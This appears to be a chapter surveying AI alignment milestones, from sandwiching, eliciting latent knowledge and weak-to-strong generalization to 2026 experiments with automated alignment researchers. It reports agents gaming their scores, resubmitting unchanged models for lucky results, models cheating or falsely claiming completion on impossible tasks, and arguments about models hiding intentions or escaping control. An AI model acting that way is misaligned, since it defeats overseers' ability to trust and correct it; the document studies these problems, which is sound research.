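| Quantum computing | Yes, for error correction | For error rates; less so for usefulness | Yes, small chips |

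## The first alignment milestones and OpenAI's four-year goal, 2021–2024

By 2021 OpenAI had trained the language model GPT-3 on far more text about illness than any doctor could read. But it had trained the model to continue text rather than to give helpful answers, so GPT-3 might answer a health question like a stranger on an internet forum. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, argued in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) that researchers should practise on cases like this one, where they would have to get good work out of a system whose knowledge in some ways exceeded theirs, as they eventually would with superhuman AI.

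### Sandwiching

Cotra's proposal, which she called sandwiching, needs a task that a model can do better than one group of people and worse than another. The less skilled group tries to get good work out of the model, using any tools but no help from the experts. The experts then grade the result. In one of her examples, software engineers train a model to write short programs, and people who can't program then try to train it equally well. In another, people who speak only French or only English supervise a translation model.

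These non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a superhuman system, except that someone can tell them afterwards whether they were right. Sandwiching can therefore test methods from scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems on work that people cannot reliably judge unaided. In one such method, debate, a model argues both sides of a question and a person picks the winner. In another, one model criticises another's work, because people often recognise a mistake once it is pointed out.

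At Anthropic, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran the first test, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). In their deliberately simple method, people chatted with a model and then chose an answer. One group of five people answered exam questions on specialised subjects. Another group answered questions about stories of some 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Everyone answered 100 questions with the model's help and 100 different ones without it. Each question had four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The researchers used existing answer keys in place of the experts.

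| Who answered | Exam questions correct | Story questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| People with the model, combined vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90% | 94% |

With the model's help, people closed about 55% of the gap between their unaided score and the experts' score on the exam questions, and about 63% on the stories. They learned to trust the model on facts but not on long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each answer option in a new conversation to see whether the model's answers contradicted each other.

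The test was easier than the real problem because participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which of their tricks worked. The team also left out two of the ten participants, who had beaten the model by scoring 84% and 89% without help. Sandwiching requires participants who know less than the model, but leaving out the best performers also makes it harder to notice when the model doesn't help.

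The participants' overconfidence is more worrying. When their combined vote on an exam question had the highest confidence the scale allowed, which the team counted as 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues did not consider the method good enough for high-stakes use. Their long-term aim was for non-experts to succeed "on the first attempt", without expert feedback, on many tasks and with increasingly capable models. The experiment showed that researchers could run such a test on existing models, but its participants were far from passing it.

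Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, had doubts about sandwiching. He told the podcast AXRP in 2023 that experts are sometimes wrong, and that the experts and non-experts need some knowledge in common. When his team asked non-programmers to find faults in code with an AI assistant, they didn't know what to ask. He also cared most about alignment research, where experts disagree about so much that nobody could provide a set of correct answers to check against.

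Leike preferred a test that uses planted flaws. Someone, ideally another AI model, adds a subtle flaw to a piece of work. Researchers then train a copy of the model being tested to pick the flawed version out of a pair, and separately ask the model to criticise the flawed work. If it picks correctly 90% of the time but mentions the flaw in only 60% of its critiques, it can detect many problems that it does not report. A gap that large would be a serious warning, while a small gap would be somewhat reassuring, provided that the planted flaws resemble the ones that matter and actually make the work worse.

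### A standard that one counterexample can defeat

In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set a much harder test in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The paper describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system considers many plans, each a sequence of actions too complicated for people to follow, and predicts what the vault's camera would show after each one. People approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. But the video can look good because the diamond is safe, or because the plan swaps the diamond for a fake or interferes with the camera.

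To predict the video correctly, the model must somehow represent the fact that the camera would no longer show the real room. The problem is to train it to report this when someone asks whether the diamond is still there. An obvious method is to train it on easy cases where people are sure of the answer, but this may not make it answer truthfully in hard cases, because two very different kinds of system could pass that training perfectly. One translates the model's internal representation into human terms, and the other predicts what a person watching the video would say. Their answers differ only when people are fooled, and by definition the training data contain no such cases. If the people labelling the data make a few mistakes, training even favours the system that predicts their answers.

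ARC's researchers treated the search for a better method as a game. A builder proposes a way to train the model, and a breaker describes a situation in which that method could produce the wrong kind of system. The situation can be unlikely, but the failure must be clear, meaning that the model gives an unambiguously false answer to a question it understands, although it has the information to answer correctly.

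For example, the builder might have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then record what really happened. A system that imitates an ordinary observer would now make mistakes in training. The breaker replies that training could produce a system that imitates an observer who checks for every trick a person could devise. That system would answer all the training questions correctly but still miss a trick that depends on undiscovered physics. The builder can then have AI assistants teach people more science, and the breaker can answer that the assistants might cost far more to train than the vault's own system, which would still know more.

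Christiano and colleagues chose this standard because they feared that a method suited to human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, before anyone had time to find another. It also lets a breaker reject a bad idea in an afternoon without training a model. The standard may still seem unreasonable, since engineers don't reject a bridge because somebody can imagine a physically possible load that would break it. A method that passes has only survived the objections people have thought of so far, and a failure doesn't show how close the builder came to a method that works. In *My research methodology*, Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible story of disastrous failure at 25–50%.

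The Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the game to the public with prizes of $5,000 to $50,000. The rules in ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge) were easier than those of the game itself. A proposal could win by handling every counterexample published so far, even if the judges then thought of a new one. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 proposals from 25 people and $70,000 in awards to eight of them. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, and the problem was still open. It was reasonable to pay for new ideas, but the prizes did not measure progress toward a solution.

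The team had hoped that by the end of 2022 it would have made significant progress toward a solution or toward a clear sense of why the problem was hard. Because either outcome would have counted as success, the goal was hard to fail. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since moved toward estimating how often a model would fail catastrophically from its internal structure, before it fails. One related idea is to detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, which is close to the original vault problem. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account, nobody has yet turned that idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

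### Four years to solve it

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, with the goal of solving "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to the problem.

The team did not expect to solve the whole problem itself, so it planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments about as well as a person. OpenAI could then run many copies, have them work out how to align a somewhat more capable successor, and repeat the process. Leike told AXRP that he wanted to automate 99% or even 99.9% of the team's tasks. At 99%, the same number of people could in principle produce up to a hundred times as much research.

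The announcement divided the work into training the automated researcher, checking the result and testing the whole procedure. The last part came closest to a pass-or-fail milestone. The team would deliberately train misaligned models, known as model organisms, and see whether its methods detected them.

Leike gave rough dates for the milestones on the AXRP podcast. After two years, in mid-2025, the team should know which techniques to use and have mostly engineering left to do. After three years, the automated researcher should be mostly finished, if AI had become capable enough by then. The fourth year would be left for aligning superintelligence. The milestones had no numerical criteria, so someone on the team would have had to judge whether it felt confident enough in its techniques.

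For the final goal, OpenAI did say, though only in a footnote, that a solution had to include evidence and arguments that would convince the machine learning and safety community. Leike explained that people easily believe what they have an incentive to believe, so his team had to persuade outside scientists and have independent assessors check the work. He thought the team was badly placed to audit OpenAI. He also said the team would have to tell the public if it missed its goal.

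This arrangement is better than the cancer virus programme's, in which contractors reviewed their own contracts. But OpenAI did not say how many researchers it had to convince, or how anyone would know whether they were convinced. Specialists disagree about how hard alignment is, so some might never accept a solution and others might accept one too soon. Leike worried most about a model that seemed probably fine while a few experts were still unsure and the company was losing, say, a billion dollars for every week of delay. His remedy was to get much better at measuring alignment, but the announcement set no target for that.

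Connor Leahy, an AI safety advocate, thought the plan itself was wrong because the first human-level AI could cause havoc before anyone got it to solve safety problems, according to a report in the South China Morning Post. Leike thought an automated researcher could be useful while doing small, self-contained tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment after a paper. The team could also measure how good a model was at deceiving people or copying itself to other computers, and compare that with how useful it was for research. He accepted that nobody knew which abilities would come first.

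### Performance gap recovered

The team's best-known experiment, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), tested whether a weak AI model could supervise a much stronger one. It used small models in place of people and large ones, up to GPT-4, in place of superhuman AI. The researchers trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained a large model on those labels, which included some mistakes. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it could do at its best.

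One might expect the student to learn its teacher's mistakes. But a large model has already learned a lot from the text in its first training, and the labels may only need to show it which task to do. The score for this is the performance gap recovered (PGR), which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes out as

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the small model's score, "weak-to-strong" is the score of the large model it taught, and "strong ceiling" is the score of the large model trained on correct answers. If these are 60%, 75% and 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the large model does no better than the small model that taught it, and 1 if it reaches the strong ceiling.

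Burns and colleagues tried three kinds of task: 22 sets of language questions on subjects such as ethics and common sense, chess puzzles, and reward modelling. In reward modelling, a model learns to predict which of two answers people will prefer. OpenAI used such models to train ChatGPT, so this was the task closest to real alignment work.

| Task | PGR when simply trained on weak labels | What helped |
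|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20% even across very large gaps; often over 50% for the largest students | Encouraging the student to trust its own confident answers: from about 25% to nearly 80% across the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers; over 40% when the two models were close in size | Training models of intermediate size in between |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the conversations, without the ratings: roughly 10 to 20 points more |

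The students nearly always did better than their teachers, which was not obvious in advance. But the score was lowest on the task that mattered most, and no method worked well on all three. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" concluded that human feedback alone will probably not be enough to align superhuman models.

They also found that students that trained for longer on weak labels often became worse, because they began to copy their teachers' mistakes. With unlimited training data, they would in theory copy those mistakes perfectly and the PGR would fall to 0. Stopping at the best moment raised the PGR on language questions by 15 points compared with training to the end, but the team did not count this as a valid method because finding that moment required the correct answers. The team had checked its methods against the correct answers many times while improving them, but it had set aside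 GPT-4 and about half of the language questions for a held-out test, which uses only cases that played no part in developing the methods.

Burns and colleagues were unusually clear about how their set-up differed from the real problem. They named two main differences:

- **Imitation.** A future model will probably be very good at predicting what people say, and may learn to imitate its human supervisors, errors included. GPT-4 had no such practice at predicting the mistakes of small models, and larger students actually copied fewer of them.
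- **Leakage.** GPT-4's first training included human writing about tasks much like the ones in the test, so its knowledge may have been easy to bring out. Nobody has written examples of superhuman work for a future model to learn from.

Both differences could make the results look better than they should. The paper added that nobody knew how superhuman models would be built. It suggested checking the analogy by having eight-year-olds supervise the strongest current models. It also raised the question of whether a reward model with a high PGR would stay accurate once another model was training to score well on it, a situation where Goodhart's law would likely cause trouble.

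PGR is a much better milestone than a count of expert-system rules, because it is a score on the task itself and anyone with two models can calculate it. But the ceiling requires correct answers, so even a better experiment could not produce a PGR for work that people cannot grade. PGR also measures the accuracy of students that had no reason to mislead their teachers. An honest model and one waiting for a better opportunity to deceive people could get the same score, which is the problem Parnas saw in testing missile defence. Burns and colleagues wrote that high-stakes use would require researchers to understand when and why their methods worked, in addition to getting strong benchmark results. PGR became more important in 2026, when researchers used it to score automated alignment researchers.

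### The end of the team

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the Superalignment team and moved its work into other research groups. The team had existed for about ten months and was still a year away from the first target date Leike had set, so it never missed a milestone and nobody had to tell the public that it had failed.

When Leike left, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. That week Fortune (2024), citing about six people familiar with the team's work, reported that it had never been allocated the promised 20%.

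OpenAI's promise of computing power for superintelligence alignment was ambiguous. The company dedicated 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, over four years, to the problem, on which it expected many teams to work. If 20% was the total for the four years, an even split would be 5% of the 2023 supply each year. Had OpenAI's total supply then doubled every year, the same amount would have been only about 0.6% of the total three years later. On a more generous reading, the team could have expected a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 computing power throughout the four years. In August 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the entire company. That could include work on current products, which the 2023 announcement had treated as separate.

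Computing power should have been the easiest part of the plan to check, since a company knows how many chips it has and who is using them. OpenAI would only have needed to state the quantity, the period and which projects counted, and publish the figure once a year. Computing power measures effort rather than results, so a team with plenty of chips could still have failed. But when a team gets far fewer resources than its plan assumed, outsiders have an early reason to doubt the rest of the schedule.

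### A checklist and some waystations

Sam Bowman, who had led the first sandwiching test, published a broader plan called *The Checklist* in September 2024, while leading safety research at Anthropic. It describes what he thought a developer like Anthropic had to accomplish for the arrival of superhuman AI to go well. The plan covers three periods, defined by what AI can do rather than by date.

Most of the items on Bowman's list belong to the period before AI can replace people in any job they can do remotely, including AI research. In that period, the developer has to keep up with the most capable models and largely solve alignment training for the first systems that can replace people in this way. It also needs security good enough to protect its models from theft, tools for examining a model's internal workings that can support strong assurances, and preparations for pausing development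 or withdrawing a model. In the next period, AI systems do much of the research needed to align their more powerful successors. Bowman listed nothing for the last period, when AI is broadly superhuman. He expected a developer to have made its most important decisions by then.

Leaving the last period empty is useful because it schedules every task for a time when people can still act. But many items have no pass mark. Two people could look at the same model and disagree about whether its developer had "largely" solved alignment training, and the developer would probably be the one to decide. Preparing for a pause is easier to check, since outsiders could ask to see the plan and ask whether the company could afford it. The items can also conflict. Keeping up with the most capable models is the one item a company already has commercial reasons to do, so it could finish that on time while the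 others fell behind.

In March 2025, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, described "waystations", intermediate goals that would leave people better placed to deal with superintelligence. His examples include automated alignment researchers, a global pause in AI development, and greatly enhanced human researchers, perhaps through computer emulations of human brains. He assessed such goals by whether they improve people's ability to make AI systems safe, to judge how dangerous they are, or to refrain from building ones that are too dangerous.

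Unlike NASA's milestones, Carlsmith's waystations are for people who have not agreed on a route. A pause would help whether alignment turns out to need better training methods or a new mathematical theory, and the same may be true of more and better researchers. But reaching these waystations is little indication of how much of the problem remains, because a pause without new ideas would make the world safer for a while but no closer to a solution. Automated researchers also raise again the question that sandwiching was meant to answer, since they only help if people can tell good alignment research from research that merely looks good.

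### Whether early success carries over

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think all of these milestones have the same flaw. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* develops Yudkowsky's argument about the first critical try by separating the time before an AI system could kill or overpower everyone from the time after. Researchers can experiment only before that point, but their methods have to work after it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test at length on the ground but often cannot repair if something goes wrong in flight.

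The objection matters because moving from one period to the other changes what is being tested. A model that could not escape human control has little to gain by trying, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of how a model that could escape would behave. Soares had given a further reason in 2022. He expected a system's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its alignment does, because failures correct bad reasoning. A system with false beliefs about engineering, for example, builds machines that don't work. If its goals differ slightly from what its developers intended, nothing comparable corrects them, and it may pursue those goals very competently.

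On this view, a sandwiching experiment can go well because the model is too weak to exploit the non-experts' mistakes. A PGR of 80% would likewise be evidence about students that could not have benefited from deceiving the smaller GPT-4-family models that supervised them. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that the experiments are well done and still argue that the next problem may be one that no weaker system had.

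Christiano replied to an earlier version of the argument in 2022. He agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he expected experiments and failures with weaker systems to provide a lot of useful feedback beforehand, as they do in ordinary research and development. Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* had already addressed the most worrying case, a model that behaves well in training and later turns on people. She thought it pretty likely that smaller acts of treachery would come first, and that researchers could look for the situations most likely to produce them. She admitted that her proposed projects were not designed to do this and that she was very uncertain how much they would help.

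Others hope to avoid one large jump in capability by having each aligned model supervise a slightly more capable one. Burns and colleagues tested a version of this using models of intermediate size between the weakest teacher and the strongest student. It clearly helped on chess puzzles, helped slightly on language questions and made no difference to reward modelling. These results offer at most mild support for the idea, and none of the models was trying to deceive its supervisor.

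The two sides mostly disagree about whether warning signs will appear early enough, and whether people will recognise them. If small deceptions come years before dangerous ones, researchers can practise on them, and a method's record on several successive models is some evidence of how it will do on later ones. But if the first system able to take control is also the first with a good reason to hide its intentions, that record could look excellent until the method fails. Written forecasts of each new model's faults would make the record more informative. If the forecasts for the next few models were correct, that would favour Christiano's view, though Yudkowsky and Soares could still say that the first model able to take control will be different. Repeated errors in the forecasts would be harder for anyone to dismiss.

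## Automated alignment researchers and their scores, 2026

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team before the team had built the automated alignment researcher at the centre of its plan. About two years later, Anthropic tried a limited version on a problem the OpenAI team had left open: how to train a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one. Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had both worked on OpenAI's 2023 experiment, took part. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the technical account, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) is a shorter one for general readers.

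The automated researchers were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own workspace and access to a server that scored its results, and all nine shared a forum and a code store. The team gave each agent a vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. The agents then proposed methods, ran experiments, read one another's findings and decided for themselves what to try next.

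Their score was performance gap recovered (PGR), a measure from OpenAI's 2023 experiment. A PGR of 0 means no gain over the weak teacher, and 1 means reaching the strong model's ceiling. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Both models were small, so a training run took less than two hours.

Two of the human researchers had first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days. Their 800 agent-hours cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

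If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, the gap is 20 points. A PGR of 0.23 means the strong model is right 64.6% of the time (60 + 0.23 × 20), and a PGR of 0.97 means 79.4%. If the gap were only two points, the same two PGRs would mean a difference of about 1.5 points in accuracy, so a PGR is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the gap.

The comparison was uneven because the people tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. If the people worked eight-hour days, the agents also had about seven times as many hours. Still, the agents succeeded in several directions that the authors had expected to fail. One fairly simple method trained the strong model first on the half of the examples that the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them, and scored 0.68. Another estimated how often the teacher was wrong on different kinds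 of example, then weighed each of the teacher's labels against the strong model's own prediction, and scored 0.78.

Without the starting directions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas, and their final score was almost triple the human score but well short of 0.97. Giving them a fixed sequence of steps also hurt their results. When they could choose their own steps, they ran short experiments first and committed to long ones only if the idea held up.

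### What the 0.97 was worth

Wen and colleagues kept the correct answers to the test questions out of the agents' workspaces, but the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and got a PGR back each time. The test set was therefore not truly held out, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it was essentially "a validation set", which researchers use to choose between versions of a method. If an agent tries hundreds of versions and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be partly due to luck. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

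The agents also found several ways to score well without solving the problem. The team had not predicted any of these, and when they fixed one weakness, the agents found others. Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified these entries, so the reported score of 0.97 excludes every trick the team noticed.

The transfer tests are better evidence. The team applied two of the agents' best methods to two other tasks, judging answers to mathematics problems and computer code. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. The last column of the table uses the same illustrative 60% and 80% as before.

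| Method and task | PGR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best human-tuned method, chat | 0.23 | 64.6% |
| Agents' best method, chat | 0.97 | 79.4% |
| Agents' best method, mathematics | 0.94 | 78.8% |
| Agents' best method, coding | 0.47 | 69.4% |
| Agents' second method, mathematics | 0.75 | 75.0% |
| Agents' second method, coding | Made results worse | – |

The best method learned something that also applied outside chat. On coding it closed less than half the gap, but that was still double the human baseline. The second method relied heavily on the guesses the strong model made before any training, and those were much worse for code.

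Finally, the team tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical account, which is more specific, identifies it as the method that treats the teacher as an unreliable instrument, which had scored 0.78. If the technical account is right, neither account reports how the 0.97 method performs on a production model.

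Wen and colleagues suspect that they did a poor job of drawing out Sonnet 4's own opinions, since they tried only a very simple way of asking for them. They may be right, but they also found that the agents tended to exploit features of the particular data and models available to them. A method that does this can fail elsewhere, as the ignition codes did outside the range of their tests.

### Ten faults with known tests

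In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents train a known fault out of a model, a task closer to everyday alignment work. The ten faults they chose included deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, giving in to prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, and reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting flaws in how success is measured.

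For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours on a small open model. Before each trial, an agent had to write a short paper on its method. AI monitors then checked that the code matched the description and used neither test data nor a stronger model's answers. The paper was frozen before the results came in, so the agent could not invent a new explanation afterwards. The training took about half an hour.

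Each fault had three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or scenarios. The agents' score on a benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that their training had closed, and the team combined these scores with a geometric mean. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another would get 30% (√(0.9 × 0.1)), compared with 50% under an ordinary average. A method that made no progress on one benchmark got a total of zero, so an agent could not neglect one benchmark and make up for it on the others. This mattered because methods that agents developed on a single benchmark did not carry over to new tests.

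The team also kept one benchmark per fault secret from the agents. On all ten, models trained with the agents' top method did better than the untrained model. The team then ran automated audits with a tool called Petri, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 both tried to draw out the fault and graded the conversation. The trained models did better for almost every fault and conversation length. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The audits were a cleaner test than anything in the April experiment because nobody had used them to choose anything, while the secret benchmarks had helped the team choose which methods to audit.

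The training also lowered models' scores for following instructions, which the headline results don't show. The team rejected any method that significantly reduced a model's score in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. The blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reports that instruction-following still fell for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. With only 200 questions, the check could not reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. The team says the check rules out a collapse but does not certify that ability is unchanged. The paper's title makes a narrower claim than the blog's, omitting "reliably" and covering only "well-characterized" failures.

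### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten faults. Each had published on at least one of the faults and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The team implemented the ideas and scored them in the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven faults, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. For three of the seven, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero.

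The people had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, whereas the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates how good the method is. If all 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved each score by two points, the highest score would be about five points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat this as a direct comparison. They add that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better.

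In a test that is harder to dismiss, they compared 30 new runs that started from the human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so a good starting idea from a person seems to add little on problems like these. But every run began with a survey of published research, and the agents stayed close to it. For the fault of agreeing with users' mistakes, 98% of their methods built on one published approach. This suggests that the agents were much better at refining human ideas than at working without them.

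Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with the $150 an hour the team paid people. At the human rate, the two researchers' week in April would have cost about $17,000, nearly as much as all the agents' work.

In a final experiment, Chen and colleagues tried something like OpenAI's original plan, in which one model helps align a slightly more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, that version scored 65% on an audit of all ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The best attempt used only about 2,400 examples.

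This is a striking result for so little data, but the agent was now optimising for the audit, so the audit was no longer an independent test. The early version had also had some alignment training already, and the released model's training had to deal with many things besides these ten faults.

The agents cheated less visibly than in April. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly for resubmitting an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance, and the team excluded all 39. The team warns that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

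Chen and colleagues list other limits. Benchmarks and audits are only proxies for how a model behaves in real use, and nobody tested whether the improvements would survive further training. Some faults may appear only after days of work, so each trial could take days instead of half an hour. Agents also have nothing to optimise when a fault is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast the faults of the next generation of AI from those of earlier ones. People could check these forecasts when the new models arrive.

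### Research that people judge badly

In May, between the two experiments, four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute warned about the wider plan in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). They consider a programme in which AI agents help to show that the next model is safe, that model helps with the one after it, and so on. They argue that the programme could convince everyone that a dangerous model was safe even if none of the agents were scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of their own).

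They distinguish between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success. A fuzzy task does not, though people may still judge it well. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a picture shows a bus, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it one. Fuzzy tasks become a problem when they are hard to supervise and human judgement is wrong in a consistent direction. Examples in alignment include deciding what an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model implies about a much larger one, and deciding how much the combined evidence should reassure people.

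Scientists have often made such mistakes. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. But in alignment, researchers could discover the mistake by releasing a misaligned superhuman system.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' errors in alignment research to be harder to find than people's, mainly because developers train agents on human approval. Suppose an agent's work contains 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. They find 55 and miss 45. Training against the reviewers' objections then cuts the obvious errors to 10 but doesn't reduce the subtle ones. Reviewers now find 19 errors, so the work looks about three times as good as before, although they still miss 41.

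Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents can produce so much work that reviewers hurry, and some future arguments may be too difficult for any person to follow. Agents may eventually design the measures as well as optimise for them, and a flaw in a measure would then affect every project that relied on it.

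Bowkis and colleagues give reasons for all this but do not measure how many errors get past reviewers. They do cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time. People caught this because they knew the tasks were impossible, which they usually would not know about an open research problem.

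### Five tests that share a flaw

Even if every individual result is sound, people can still make mistakes when they combine them. Suppose five safety tests each wrongly pass a bad system 10% of the time. If the tests err independently, a bad system has a 1 in 100,000 chance (0.1⁵) of passing all five. If they all share one flaw, so that the same systems fool every test, the chance is 1 in 10.

Even a little overlap between the tests' errors matters. Suppose 1% of bad systems have a fault that none of the tests can detect, and the rest of each test's errors are independent. Each test still wrongly passes 10% of bad systems, but now about 1 in 100 passes all five, a thousand times as many as with fully independent tests. Adding more tests that miss the same fault would barely lower that rate. The last column shows how much five passes should reassure someone who thought a system had an even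 chance of being bad, assuming good systems always pass.

| What the tests share | Bad systems that pass all five | Chance that the system is bad after five passes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% |
| A tenth of their errors | About 1 in 100 | About 1% |
| All their errors | 1 in 10 | About 9% |

Someone who sees only the five passes cannot tell which row applies. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each support a model's safety but all assume the same theory of how AI models behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten fail. Automated research makes this more likely, because copies of one model share training and tend to make the same mistakes. Agreement among nine Claude agents is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among nine separate laboratories. Shared errors can also appear suddenly, if a new model learns to do something that earlier papers had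 assumed was impossible.

One response is to rely on a few decisive experiments, so that there is less evidence to combine. But someone has to choose those experiments, and if an agent does, people have to trust its judgement. Developers could also train agents on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over to harder ones, but they cannot check this without a way to grade the harder tasks. Scalable oversight might make such grading possible by breaking a hard question into parts that people can judge. But existing methods such as debate have no good way to combine the answers to those parts when the answers are uncertain and their errors overlap.

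Bowkis and colleagues suggest several experiments on the problem. In one, a team uses an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team tries to find them with AI help. This would at least measure how often reviewers miss planted errors, and any assessment built on AI research ought to include that rate.

### Whether to automate the measurable problems first

Both Anthropic teams deliberately chose problems with a score. Wen and colleagues argue that if agents take over well-specified work, people will have more time for vaguer and riskier ideas. They also hope progress on the measurable problem will help with less measurable ones. If agents found a general way to train a strong model under weak supervision, developers could use it to train agents on fuzzy research, where human supervision is weak. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis's paper as a reason to begin with benchmarks,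 since a test that people specify in advance leaves less room for bad judgement.

This answers part of the objection. A benchmark can show that a model gives in to users less often, but someone still has to decide whether it measures the behaviour that matters and what the result implies for a more capable model.

Joe Carlsmith examined this a year earlier in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), which sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, such as weak-to-strong training, they check whether a score has improved. In what he calls normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. This is harder, but scientists have a good record of answering such questions. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can do little but think and argue, and they often continue to disagree.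 Carlsmith puts some alignment research in this last group, including at least part of any safety case.

Carlsmith nevertheless thinks developers have a real chance of automating alignment research safely. His plan starts where Anthropic did, with agents doing large amounts of experimental work. Much of this work would go into finding better ways to evaluate research, such as testing methods of scalable oversight, studying how models' behaviour generalises and examining their internal workings. People could then use these methods to evaluate the conceptual work. The plan can succeed only if people are able to evaluate the research, the agents don't sabotage it (or people get good work out of them anyway), and developers give it enough time, computing power and staff. He thinks any of these conditions could plausibly fail.

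In the LessWrong replies to the essay, one reader objected that ordinary science also depends heavily on conceptual progress, so it may be harder to automate than Carlsmith suggests. On a separate point, Carlsmith agreed that research to make AI more capable may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research. If so, the same agents could speed up both kinds of research and still leave alignment further behind.

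The two Anthropic experiments are good evidence that agents can do "number go up" work. They provide much less evidence about whether agents can interpret an experiment that comes without a score, and almost none about whether they can judge a safety case. Starting with measurable problems still seems right. Each attempt takes few resources, so little is wasted if it fails, and researchers learned a good deal from the April experiment about how scores go wrong, some of which the August design took into account. Better scores have not yet been shown to lead to better judgement on fuzzy work. Neither Anthropic team has tested this, but developers could do so by training agents with the new methods and seeing whether they find more of the planted errors in Bowkis's proposed experiment.

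Paul Christiano gave his view in an interview with Patel in November, after both experiments had come out. According to Patel's summary, he thinks fixing reward hacking and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will work out a solution while they are rapidly improving. People would then have to rely on automated alignment research when they had the least time to check it.

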